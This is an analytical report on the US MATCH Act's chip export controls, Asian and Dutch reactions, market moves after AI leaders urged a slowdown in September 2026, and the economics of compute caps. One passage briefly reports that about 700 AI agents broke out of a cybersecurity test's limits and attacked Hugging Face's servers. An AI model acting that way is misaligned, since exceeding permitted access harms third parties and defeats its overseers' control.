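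Parliament then wrote to Congress directly, which was unusual. A motion calling on Congress to reject the bill in its current form passed with broad support, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). In its letter, the foreign trade committee recalled the long friendship between the two countries and warned that the bill replaces partnership with coercion.

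Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten criticized the MATCH Act in Paris alongside French President Emmanuel Macron. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) describes him as seeking European support against Washington. On December 4 he announced that the cabinet would send its own letter to Congress. According to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026), he called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements. He also said that several European countries had shown solidarity.

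So far that solidarity has consisted of statements, and no European government has publicly backed it with a threat, such as tariffs or a refusal to service machines in American factories. ASML could in principle seriously harm Intel or Micron by withholding spare parts, but it would be hurting some of its best customers and risking its American operations.

### Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the industry associations

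None of the three Asian governments appears to have campaigned against the bill as publicly as the Dutch. Their interests differ because equipment controls take customers from toolmakers but handicap chipmakers' Chinese competitors.

The bill would hurt some Japanese companies and help others. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, names Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets, alongside ASML. Canon would lose less than Nikon because its lithography machines are simpler than Nikon's immersion machines. Tokyo Electron has relied on China for a larger share of its revenue than ASML does in 2026. But the memory maker Kioxia would gain if its Chinese competitor YMTC could no longer get its tools serviced.

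Japan has resisted such demands before. In 2024 American officials pressed Japan and the Netherlands to restrict servicing in China and threatened to use the foreign direct product rule if they refused, according to press reports at the time. Both governments resisted, and both were exempted from the rule that December. The exemption may have encouraged the Japanese government to think that quiet negotiation works better than public protest.

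The bill could even benefit South Korea. It exempts the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK hynix and restricts CXMT and YMTC, two Chinese rivals trying to take their customers. One of the Bank of Korea's main worries is that Chinese memory makers will expand just as AI demand weakens. A control that kept modern tools out of their factories would reduce that risk. Korean companies that make chip tools would lose Chinese sales, but they are small compared with Samsung and SK hynix.

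Taiwan has a similar interest. It makes little of the equipment the bill covers, and its older foundries have struggled against cheap Chinese competition. TSMC's plant in Nanjing is exempt.

The industry associations have members with opposing interests. In July 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies and some foreign ones, asked the US government to hold off on further restrictions. In January 2024 it complained that American toolmakers faced stricter rules than their foreign competitors. The two positions are consistent, because its members would like fewer controls but want their competitors to face any that exist. SEMI, the global association for equipment and materials suppliers, has long preferred controls that governments adopt together. It has American, Dutch and Japanese members, so it is badly placed to lead a campaign for or against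 a bill that would shift business from some members to others.

### How good are the objections?

ASML could bear the loss of its Chinese sales in 2026, when its total sales are growing by more than all it sells in China. But Chinese orders also help support equipment makers when demand elsewhere falls, as they did in the slump of 2023. If AI companies stopped building data centers in 2028, ASML would want its Chinese customers back, and by then they might have found other suppliers.

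Sovereignty is the objection that Dutch ministers stress most. In their May answers to parliament, they oppose the bill's reach across borders before they mention money, and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) lists sovereignty ahead of economic risk. The government's record suggests that this concern is sincere and not just a cover for ASML's profits, even though a principle wins more support in Paris than a company's sales do. In 2024 the government took over the licensing of two machines that Washington already controlled, which gained ASML little and mainly moved the decision to The Hague.

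The Netherlands also faces a legal obstacle because it controls exports under a European Union regulation. The Dutch government says that the regulation requires it to treat countries alike and judge each application on its merits, and that an export control is not an export ban. A rule that presumes refusal for every factory in China would be hard to fit into that system. The Netherlands might have to reinterpret European law within five months or let the American rule take effect.

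The danger of Chinese retaliation has grown since 2023. That July, shortly before Japan's rules took effect, China announced that exporters would need licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe retaliation if it tightened its controls, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. In October 2025 China said it would require licenses for foreign-made goods that contained even tiny amounts of its rare earths, a measure that closely resembles the American rule on foreign-made goods. China suspended the measure the next month as part of a truce with the United States.

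The Netherlands has felt such pressure directly. In September 2025 its government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because it feared the owner would move production and knowledge out of Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's large factory in Guangdong, and European carmakers began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The dispute was not about AI, but it showed Dutch ministers how quickly China can hurt industries much larger than ASML. When the three chip bills moved toward inclusion in the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

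ASML's chief executive has called further limits on DUV sales counterproductive. The usual argument is that a Chinese factory that can't buy a foreign tool will pay a Chinese company to develop one. This has plausibly happened with etching and deposition machines, for which Chinese factories had relied on American suppliers. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, makes both, and its revenue roughly doubled from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024.

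The argument that controls speed up China's development of its own equipment is weaker for lithography. China was subsidizing its own lithography machines long before 2022 and would surely continue if the controls ended. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet produced working chips. Chinese companies have also been slow to make immersion machines in volume. Controls may well increase China's effort without producing results much sooner, and in the meantime Chinese factories have fewer machines. That could suit a government that expects the next few years of AI development to matter most, but it is bad for ASML, which wants to sell machines in the 2030s.

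The bill reflects this worry only in part. Officials would review every year which machines China can make for itself, so some could drop off the list. But immersion DUV machines are on a minimum list set by the bill itself and would stay there until the law expired, even if a Chinese company had begun to make good ones.

### Does AI demand make controls easier to accept?

A chip producer with more AI orders than it can fill loses little when Washington cuts off one customer, so it may accept a control that it would fight in a slump. But strong AI demand also makes the producer more important to its own government and to its American customers, which might give it more power to refuse.

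The chipmakers' behavior mostly fits the idea that full order books make controls easier to accept. TSMC replaced Huawei as a customer and later gave up Chinese AI customers without a public fight. The HBM rule barely affected SK hynix, while Samsung, which had less access to the AI boom at the time, had more to lose. Nvidia may also fit the pattern. It lobbied against restrictions in 2025, but in December 2026 Senator Jim Banks said that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, now supported his bill. By then Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. Political pressure may explain the change just as well as demand does, since Huang was facing a Senate hearing on chip smuggling.

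TSMC's case is weaker evidence than it seems. The company replaced Huawei's orders during the pandemic, when people were buying phones and laptops, so strong demand for any kind of chip would have been enough. Taiwan also depends on the United States for its defense and might have complied even if TSMC's factories had been half empty.

ASML doesn't fit the pattern. AI demand exceeds what the company can supply, yet it and the Dutch government are resisting export controls harder than they did in 2023. This is partly because EUV orders don't replace DUV orders, and ASML could sell only some of the DUV machines outside China.

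The AI boom and a change in American demands could each help explain the Dutch campaign. The boom may have made ASML powerful enough to resist, and the timing fits. But in 2023 the United States negotiated over only a few advanced machines, and ASML's sales to China kept rising. In 2026 Congress is proposing to restrict all immersion machines and their maintenance, with a deadline and a threat, and the Dutch government might have objected to that even without an AI boom.

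The resistance hasn't achieved much either. The April substitute gave allies more time and softened the rule on servicing, but the extra time was gone by December, and American toolmakers also had reasons to want a milder bill. A concession that only the Dutch wanted, such as an exemption for countries with their own case-by-case licensing, would be better evidence of influence.

The permissions for Korean plants in China allow a more direct comparison, because the US government made decisions about the same factories at two levels of AI demand. In October 2023, when Samsung's chip division was losing money, it gave the plants indefinite permission. In August 2025, when SK hynix led the HBM market and Nvidia depended on it, the US government revoked that permission, and it later offered permission for a single year. South Korea's terms got worse as AI demand rose, which is some evidence against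 the idea that a boom makes producers hard to pressure. The comparison is imperfect, because a new American president took office between the two decisions.

Chipmakers therefore seem to lose less from export controls when demand is strong, but strong demand does not seem to give anyone much more bargaining power. For equipment makers, a control's scope and how Washington imposes it appear to matter more than how many orders they have.

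### Which objections would apply to a general limit?

The MATCH Act concerns sales to China, and nobody in this dispute has had to decide whether to limit AI compute for everyone. Only some of the Dutch objections would also apply to a general limit.

Much of the complaint about sovereignty would not apply to a limit set by a treaty that the Netherlands had helped to negotiate. The Dutch government told parliament in May that it seeks agreement on export controls with as many countries as possible, and that its rules do not single out any country. A limit that applied to every buyer would fit those principles better than the MATCH Act does. The complaint would apply in full if Washington used its power over American parts to impose a limit on its allies.

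If China joined the agreement, it would have little reason to retaliate against the Netherlands or Japan for complying. Chinese companies might still develop their own chipmaking machines, but inspectors could count the chips they made. If China stayed out, the risks of retaliation and of China developing its own machines would remain, and the Dutch could also object that they were giving up sales everywhere while China caught up.

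Lost sales are the objection that would grow under a freeze on chipmaking capacity. The MATCH Act threatens at most about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and the company would keep its customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. A freeze could remove more than half of its revenue, and ASML could not make up the loss by selling to another region. The Dutch government is already campaigning against the MATCH Act, though it is impossible to tell how much of its anger is about money and how much is about being ordered around.

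The record is an even weaker guide to how South Korea and Taiwan would respond to a general limit on compute. The controls they have accepted left their largest companies' factories full, and the MATCH Act would hold back those companies' Chinese competitors. A general limit would reduce orders from Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, whose demand made the earlier controls so easy to accept.

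## What happened in these economies when AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026?

Chip shares fell sharply in Seoul and Amsterdam on September 14, 2026, the first trading day after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down. The fall in Seoul was about as large as on other bad days for AI shares, and the market there had recovered by September 22. A Korean newspaper and the chairman of a Taiwanese manufacturer took the safety concerns seriously but opposed a halt. President Trump had already rejected a slowdown, so nobody in these economies had to decide whether to fight one.

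### The appeals and Washington's answer

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies asked governments to create an international framework that could slow the most advanced AI development if its risks outpaced human oversight, according to *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026). They did not ask governments to slow development yet.

Amodei called for the slowdown on Saturday, September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He expected progress to seem fast even at the slower pace.

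Before the essay appeared, two Anthropic researchers had resigned with public warnings about human extinction. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had also reported in August that about 700 AI agents went beyond the limits of an OpenAI cybersecurity test and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. 오 and 윤 (2026), in *"이대론 인류멸종" VS "中 감속할까"*, describe Amodei's remedy as three steps: AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards, and they would then seek coordination with China and others. Anthropic said it would start on the first step alone.

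None of these steps limits chips or data centers. A developer could delay its next model and still buy as many chips as before, using them to study safety or to serve more customers with its existing models. Amodei's proposal could still have reduced demand for chips if companies had trained fewer or smaller models.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed a slower pace. Their companies are among the largest users of chips made in Taiwan and South Korea. Altman added on Monday that pacing did not mean stopping (Moadel, 2026, *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff*).

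Trump rejected the idea on Sunday, September 13, during a visit to Ireland. He said America had to stay ahead of China, according to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. That same weekend, Chinese President Xi Jinping promoted a Chinese-led network for open-source AI at a summit in New Delhi. Amodei conceded that a limit the United States and China could verify might not be achievable.

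When the Seoul stock exchange opened on Monday morning, investors could already know that the American government opposed a slowdown. Their reaction shows how they judged an appeal without government support, which threatens chip sales much less than a law or treaty would.

### Trading on September 14

| | Main share index | Companies tied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul | KOSPI −3.3% | SK hynix −6.4%, Samsung −4.1% |
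| Taipei | Taiex −0.7% | TSMC −3.5% (its US-listed shares, later that day) |
| Tokyo | Nikkei −0.8%, Topix +0.7% | SoftBank down more than 10% |
| Amsterdam | AEX almost unchanged | ASM International almost −9%, BESI −7%, ASML −6.1% |

The Korean figures come from *KOSPI falls below 6,700 on AI growth, oil, rate concerns* (Lee, 2026). The press also reported a 7% fall for SK hynix that day, but that figure referred to the company's American shares in early trading. Seoul's index opened 3.1% lower and closed only slightly below that level, which suggests that investors were responding to weekend news. Lee Kyoung-min of Daishin Securities called the controversy over the pace of AI development the main cause, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul stocks dip over 3% on Mideast uncertainties, AI warnings* (2026).

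Foreign investors and Korean institutions sold a net 4.46 trillion won of shares, while individual investors bought a net 2.97 trillion won. Many Korean households evidently saw the fall as a chance to buy. Those who bought chip shares gained a larger personal stake in AI demand.

Taiwan's stock market fell only slightly at first. The Taiex closed down 0.70% (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan shares close down 0.70%*, 2026) after technology shares recovered during the day (Focus Taiwan, *Taiex ends down but recoups some losses on tech, financial rebound*, 2026). It lost another 0.8% on Tuesday, and this time dealers blamed the slowdown calls (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan shares close lower as tech stocks fall on AI concerns*, 2026). TSMC is such a large part of the Taiex that its shares can't have fallen as far as ASML's unless other shares rose strongly. If TSMC made up 40% of the index, for example, a 6%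 fall in its shares alone would have taken 2.4% off the Taiex.

In Tokyo, the Nikkei lost about 2% in the morning as investors sold AI and chip shares, but it recovered more than half of that by the close. Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end mixed as AI slowdown calls weigh* (2026) links a fall in the shares of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, to a report that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. That report may be connected to the calls for a slowdown, because 張 (2026), in *科技巨擘籲放緩發展AI！ 美股費半重挫近6%、台積電ADR跌3.52％*, says that OpenAI had postponed the sale over safety concerns.

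The largest falls among chip companies were in Amsterdam. Nieuws.nl's *Chipbedrijven noteren flink lager, AEX sluit met klein verlies* (2026) reports that investors there took the AI companies' worries seriously. Equipment makers lost 6% to 9%, memory makers 4% to 6%, and TSMC less than 4%. That order fits the idea that equipment makers are more exposed to slower growth in AI. But these figures cover only a handful of companies on a single day, and the shares of smaller companies such as ASM International and BESI tend to swing more than TSMC's on any news.

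### What one day of trading can show

Economists measure the effect of news on a company with an event study. They first estimate how the company's shares usually move with the market, often from about a year of earlier prices. They use that relationship to predict what the shares would have done on the day of the news, and subtract the prediction from what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

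Here *β* is how far the shares usually move when the market moves by 1%, and *α* is their average return when the market is flat. The last step is to compare the abnormal return with its usual size on days without special news. A 3% abnormal fall means much more for a water utility than for a memory maker whose shares often move by that amount.

SK hynix's shares fell 6.35% on September 14, and the KOSPI fell 3.26%. If *α* is zero and the shares usually move one for one with the index, the abnormal return was −6.35% + 3.26%, or about −3.1%. If the shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the index, the abnormal return was only about −1.5%. Both figures probably understate the effect, because SK hynix and Samsung make up a large part of the KOSPI and pulled it down.

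The evidence from Amsterdam is better. The AEX hardly changed, so almost all of ASML's 6.1% fall was abnormal under the same assumption. If the news had been bad for every company, the whole index would have fallen.

However, some other news was particularly bad for chip shares. The yield on ten-year American government bonds briefly passed 5%, its highest since October 2023, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that week at about 92%. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits, so they tend to hurt companies whose share prices depend on years of expected growth. Oil prices were also rising, because Saudi Arabia had shut a major pipeline and diplomats had postponed talks on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. South Korea imports nearly all its oil, which may help explain why Hyundai Motor's shares fell 2.9% that day.

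Korean shares had also started falling before Amodei published his essay, so some of Monday's selling might have happened anyway. September 15 was their fourth losing session in a row, according to The Korea Herald's *Stocks extend losing streak to 4th session on external uncertainties* (2026), so the losses began two sessions before that weekend. *중동 불안에 AI 규제론 겹쳐… 코스피 또 주르륵* (구, 2026) reports that the Korean market had lost more than 270 trillion won in value within a month.

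Event studies work best with dozens of similar events, because unrelated news then tends to average out, but this one covers a single weekend. Prices on the four stock exchanges reacted to the same news, and many of the same investment funds trade on all of them, so they don't count as four separate tests.

Even a perfect measurement of the market reaction would not show how much chipmakers would lose in a slowdown, because share prices respond to the loss investors expect multiplied by how likely they think it is. If a real slowdown would halve SK hynix's value, an abnormal fall of 3% means that investors raised the probability of a slowdown by six percentage points. If it would reduce the company's value by only a fifth, the same fall means they raised it by 15 points. Trump opposed a slowdown, so investors may have thought it unlikely, and share prices could have moved little even if chipmakers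 had a great deal to lose.

### Was the call worse than ordinary bad news?

The KOSPI has fallen further on several other days in 2026 when investors worried about AI.

| Date | News that reporters linked to the fall | KOSPI |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Nvidia's possible financing of an OpenAI data center, Chinese competition | −7.3% (early trading) |
| September 14 | Calls to slow AI, oil prices, interest rates | −3.3% (close) |
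| September 28 | American bond yields, the AI supply chain | −2.7% (close) |
| November 5 | Possible American regulation of data centers | −5.3% (close) |
| November 6 | Delays in building data centers | Down more than 8% (early trading) |
| December 4 | Stalled revenue growth at OpenAI | Down more than 5% (close) |

The most useful comparison is with September 28, which was only two weeks later and has closing prices for the same companies. Samsung's shares fell 5.4% and SK hynix's fell 5.1%, according to *KOSPI falls below 7,000 as chip heavyweights slide after Chuseok* (Jun, 2026). Their average loss was 5.2%, the same as on September 14, although nobody had just called for a slowdown. Investors were instead worried about interest rates, AI suppliers and a possible stock market listing of Solidigm, SK hynix's American flash memory business.

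The July fall was larger, with SK hynix shares falling as much as 10.9% during the morning of July 28, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026). Nvidia was reportedly considering a guarantee of about $250 billion for an OpenAI data center project, and investors wondered how much Nvidia was funding its own sales. They also had new reasons to worry about Chinese competition, including a strong stock market debut by the memory maker CXMT.

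On December 4 the KOSPI went from a gain of nearly 3% to a loss of more than 5%, according to *아침에 3% 오르던 코스피, 오후엔 5% 폭락…어떤 기사 쏟아졌길래 맥 못췄나* (이, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below the company's forecast. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing resources by the end of the decade, so its revenue directly affects whether it can pay for the chips that suppliers expect to sell. Some investors were also taking profits after a recent rise in prices.

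The same pattern is even clearer in Japan, where the Nikkei fell 0.8% on September 14 but 4.9% on October 15, when American inflation came in high and an American data center operator's bonds plunged, according to Xinhua's *Japan's Nikkei suffers 3rd largest single-day point loss on AI, chip sell-off* (2026). It fell another 5.1% on November 23 on concerns about AI spending and high share prices, according to International Business Times' *Nikkei 225 Plunges 5% in Fifth-Biggest Point Drop Ever* (2026).

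These comparisons are biased toward large falls, because people remember the days when prices dropped a lot. Bad news about AI demand sometimes has little effect on share prices. Nieuws.nl's *Chipbedrijven dalen in AEX na tegenvallende OpenAI-omzet* (2026) reports that ASML, ASM International and BESI were down by no more than 1% shortly after trading began on October 9, following earlier reports of disappointing revenue at OpenAI. Shares in Dutch equipment makers may therefore have fallen more in response to the call for a slowdown than to one weak report about demand, although the first minutes of trading are not a good comparison for a full day.

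The losses of September 14 also didn't last. By September 22 the KOSPI had reached 7,018 (Park, 2026, *KOSPI loses early gains as US tech rally fails to lift market*), about 1.6% above its close on the Friday before Amodei's essay. The Taiex set an intraday record the same day (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Taiex closes slightly higher after surging to record intraday high*). Investors may have concluded that Trump's refusal had settled the matter, or a rally in American AI shares may have lifted both markets.

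The fall in Korean stocks on November 5 is the best available sign of how investors would react to a limit that a government might actually impose. The KOSPI lost 5.3% that day, well over one and a half times its loss on September 14. The Democrats had done well in the American midterm elections, and investors feared tighter regulation of AI data centers, according to Choi (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix slide 10% as AI data center fears spread*. Nobody had written a rule yet, but the elections had strengthened a party that might write one, and Korean memory chips go into data centers.

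The next morning's sell-off is harder to attribute to either regulation or demand. American chip shares had lost more than 12% overnight on fears of construction delays, and SK hynix was down more than 10% in Seoul. *AI investment fears spark panic selling in Samsung, SK hynix* (Park, 2026) describes a general fear that the AI investment cycle was close to its peak. A memory maker loses the same order whether a regulator, a power shortage or a lender stops a data center. Investors seem to care mostly about how many data centers get built, and Amodei had not asked anyone to build fewer.

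### What people in these economies said

The Korea Herald's *AI acceleration* (2026), an editorial published on September 16, took the warning seriously, citing the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that loss of control was no longer science fiction. But it argued that a worldwide slowdown was unlikely to work, because AI promises large profits and neither the United States nor China would slow down while the other continued. It also noted that some critics suspect AI companies of wanting rules that would burden smaller competitors.

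The editorial concluded that South Korea could not let itself fall further behind the two leading countries in AI models. "Slowing its own effort would turn caution into dependency," it argued. The objection is that South Korea would have to rely on foreign AI, not that it would lose sales of memory chips, even though its economy depends heavily on them.

That objection is much weaker against a limit that applies to everyone. If American and Chinese developers also had to slow down, South Korea's gap with them would not widen and might shrink. The editorial called on governments to set enforceable expectations for AI companies and to cooperate on testing, incident reporting and verification, all of which a real limit would need. A cap on installed compute would probably still have conflicted with the editorial's position, because it also urged South Korea to connect its chip industry with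 new AI data centers.

In Taiwan, T.H. Tung, the chairman of the electronics manufacturer Pegatron, compared the AI race to three sports cars racing each other through city streets. At a forum on September 18, he favored controlling the risks over halting innovation, according to *AI safety debate heats up* (Liao, 2026). Pegatron builds servers, so Tung has a commercial reason to oppose a halt, but outside evaluators and safety tests would cost the company little as long as its customers kept ordering.

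Official bodies have mostly discussed a slowdown as an economic risk, as the Bank of Korea did in its October estimate and Taiwan's statistics agency did in its November forecast. Neither institution took a position in these publications on whether AI companies should slow down. A finance ministry could use the same numbers to argue against a limit or to calculate how much compensation to ask for.

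Polls on AI in general suggest that South Korean politicians would feel little public pressure to support a slowdown. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, the lowest share in 25 countries. The figure for Americans was 50%. The survey had no question about slowing AI development, and it took place before the incidents that prompted Amodei's essay. A more useful poll would measure whether people would accept slower AI progress if it reduced chip exports, and whether their answers would change if other countries had to obey the same limit.

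### Why there might be no campaign to see

An editorial and a speech at a forum are not an organized campaign, and they are not evidence of what ministers, unions or the largest chipmakers thought. Some of these may have objected in private, but they would have had good reasons to stay out of the argument.

Trump had rejected the proposal before Asian markets opened. China's government also dismissed the warnings as fearmongering, according to the Korea Herald editorial. With both governments opposed, Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers that wanted to stop a slowdown had little reason to spend money and political favors fighting it. They could leave that to Washington, which had more power to stop one.

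The proposal also left existing orders unchanged, and no hyperscaler had cut its spending plans when markets opened in New York on September 14. Madison Rezaei, an analyst at Bernstein, pointed out that Amodei had not called for less investment or for an end to training, though "many investors have started to question what happens if training slows." A company with orders booked years ahead could reasonably wait to see whether any customers canceled.

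Publicly opposing the call would have meant criticizing current or prospective customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Letting these customers argue among themselves is easier than telling them their safety concerns are bad for business. Some executives may also share those concerns, as Tung's remarks suggest he does.

In any case, there was little time to organize opposition. The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act had a published bill to oppose and grew over months. Amodei's essay lost the support it most needed within about a day.

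Silence from companies and governments in these economies in September would therefore be poor evidence that they would accept a slowdown. Their response to American rules on data centers, which investors began to fear in November, would be a better test. Such rules would directly threaten memory orders and might have enough support in Congress to pass. If Samsung, SK hynix or the South Korean government starts lobbying against them, the most likely reason for any silence in September is that there wasn't yet a serious limit to oppose.

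## What would different compute caps cost the chip-producing economies?

A compute cap could cost Taiwan and South Korea most of their AI sales or very little, depending on what it limits. A high ceiling on training runs would leave most chip demand in place, because developers also use their chips for many other things. A limit on chip output might raise chipmakers' revenue, since scarce chips sell for more. But a limit on how much compute buyers may own would probably lower both sales and prices. Equipment makers would do badly under any rule that stopped chipmakers from expanding.

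Scher and colleagues list among their draft treaty's drawbacks that it "would impose costs on industry and financial markets", but they give no figure. Simple calculations can at least show which producers would lose most under each cap design.

### What developers use their chips for

AI developers use chips to run models for customers, test research ideas, and do the long final training runs that produce new models. A cap on the size of training runs restricts only the final runs and any experiment large enough to reach the cap. Its cost to chip producers therefore depends on how much compute goes to each kind of work.

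Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). OpenAI's split in 2024 was similar. Epoch AI estimated that it spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and about $2 billion on running models for users. Only a minority of the research money paid for the final training runs of models OpenAI released.

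Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI compute goes into running finished systems, which isn't true of these two companies. It may still be true of the whole industry, because Google and Meta also use many accelerators to rank search results, advertisements and videos.

Training a model and running it are also harder to separate than they look in a company's accounts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well. The chips spend much of their time running the model to produce these attempts, but all of it would be booked as training. A rule that counted only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would miss all of this work.

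The split could also change in response to a limit. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it allocates compute and says it expects its figures to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace. Chips that a developer can't use for one purpose usually have another use, at least while customers are waiting for capacity.

### A ceiling on the largest training runs

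Most published compute caps are far below what leading developers use now. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, draws on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews such proposals and describes two, one by Bilge and one by Miotti and Wasil, that would let only an international laboratory train the largest models.

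| Proposal | Threshold in operations | Rule above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may train |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ | Only a multinational consortium may train |
| Scher and colleagues, lower threshold | 10²² | Developers need approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues, upper threshold | 10²⁴ | Nobody may train |

Scher and colleagues estimate that even OpenAI's free model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five times their upper threshold. Much more capable models have since replaced it.

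An H100 running at a realistic speed needs about 280,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. At $2.50 an hour, for example, the largest legal run would cost about $700,000. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. If two thirds of that went to research, the company would need more than 9,000 of the largest legal runs every quarter to spend that research money. It would not do that, and the draft's restrictions on research would forbid much of the work anyway, so a ceiling this low amounts to a halt.

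A ceiling at the size of today's largest training runs would reduce chip demand only slightly. Suppose final training runs take 10% of a developer's compute, other research takes 60%, and customers take 30%. Even if the rule stopped every final run, demand would fall by at most a tenth, and probably by less, because researchers and customers would want the freed chips. TSMC and SK hynix would lose little revenue, and ASML would lose orders only if chipmakers expected slower growth and built fewer factories.

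The proposed international laboratory would also be a new customer, and it would need many chips because it would carry out all the world's largest training runs. A single buyer can often bargain for low prices, but TSMC would be nearly the only seller of the most advanced processors, so it's hard to predict which side would get the better deal.

### A limit on the growth of installed compute

The world's AI compute has been doubling about every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose the world had 100 units of compute a year ago and has 330 now, with no chips retired, so that chipmakers sold 230 units over the past year. A cap on growth would change the coming year's sales as follows.

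| Growth allowed in the coming year | Units sold | Change from the past year |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (growth continues at 230%) | 759 | +230% |
| 100% | 330 | +43% |
| 70% | 231 | 0% |
| 50% | 165 | −28% |
| 20% | 66 | −71% |

Even a rule that let the world's AI compute grow by 50% a year would cut chip sales by more than a quarter. Sales would then grow again by 50% a year, but from that lower level.

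The number of chips would fall further than the amount of compute. If this year's chips are 40% faster than last year's, chipmakers can supply the same compute with 29% fewer chips. TSMC would therefore need a cap that allowed growth of nearly 100% to ship as many chips as the year before. Retirements would help a little, because owners could replace old accelerators with new ones that do the same work on less electricity.

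Such a cap would sharply slow the growth in developers' spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and now spends at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If a cap held it to a doubling, it would still spend about $80 billion in the following year, but that is half of what its suppliers might have planned for.

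Memory makers might do better than TSMC under a cap measured in H100-equivalents, because that unit counts a chip's operations but not its memory. Chips that serve a model to customers are often idle while data arrives from memory, so an owner who has reached the cap could get more from the permitted chips by choosing ones with more HBM. Samsung and SK hynix would then sell more memory per accelerator, although probably not enough to make up for a large drop in the number of accelerators. A government could close this loophole by counting memory speed as well.

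### Who gains when chips are scarce?

A limit on chip output restricts sellers, and that can work in their favor. The effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by 1%. Suppose it is −0.5, so that a 1% price increase reduces purchases by about half a percent. This number is only illustrative. If the elasticity stays the same at every price, the quantity *Q* that buyers want at price *P* is

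*Q* = *A* × *P*^(−0.5)

where *A* measures the overall strength of demand. Set price, quantity and *A* to 1 at the start.

If a treaty cuts chip output by 10%, the price has to rise until buyers want only 0.9 units. That means *P*^(−0.5) = 0.9, so *P* = 1/0.9² = 1.23, a rise of about 23%. Revenue is price times quantity, or 1.23 × 0.9 = 1.11, so chipmakers earn about 11% more from selling fewer chips. They also spend less on wafers and chemicals.

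Suppose instead that a treaty restricts buyers, so they want 10% fewer chips at every price, while factories make as many as before. *A* falls to 0.9, and the price falls until buyers take the whole output. This happens when 0.9 × *P*^(−0.5) = 1, so *P* = 0.9² = 0.81. The price falls by 19%, and so does revenue, since the quantity sold hasn't changed.

Chipmakers might keep output up under a limit on buyers because they have already paid for the factories, and another wafer costs them little. If they did cut output by 10%, the price would return to its starting level, and revenue would fall 10% below its pre-treaty level instead of 19%. Buyers would then have as many chips as under a limit on output, which would raise chipmakers' revenue by 11%. Chipmakers earn less under a limit on buyers because it makes permission to own a chip valuable, rather than the chip itself.

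A hard cap on installed compute could be worse for producers than the example suggests, because buyers couldn't legally own more chips even if prices fell. Producers with spare capacity would compete for a fixed number of orders. Three large memory makers might cut prices to win them, while TSMC, which has hardly any rivals in the most advanced processors, could probably hold its prices.

The elasticity changes the answer a great deal.

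| Elasticity | Output cut by 10%: price | Output cut by 10%: revenue | Demand cut by 10%, output fixed: price and revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | +52% | +37% | −34% |
| −0.5 | +23% | +11% | −19% |
| −1 | +11% | 0% | −10% |
| −2 | +5% | −5% | −5% |

Chipmakers gain revenue from a limit on output only if the price elasticity of demand is between 0 and −1. At −2, revenue is the same whichever side the treaty restricts.

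### What is the real elasticity?

Some evidence suggests that demand for AI compute responds little to price over a few months. 钛媒体 reports that Anthropic's third-quarter spending included $5 billion of short-term commitments, for compute that cost significantly more than similar compute under multi-year contracts. A company that pays a large premium for compute now, when it could wait for cheaper compute, is not very sensitive to price.

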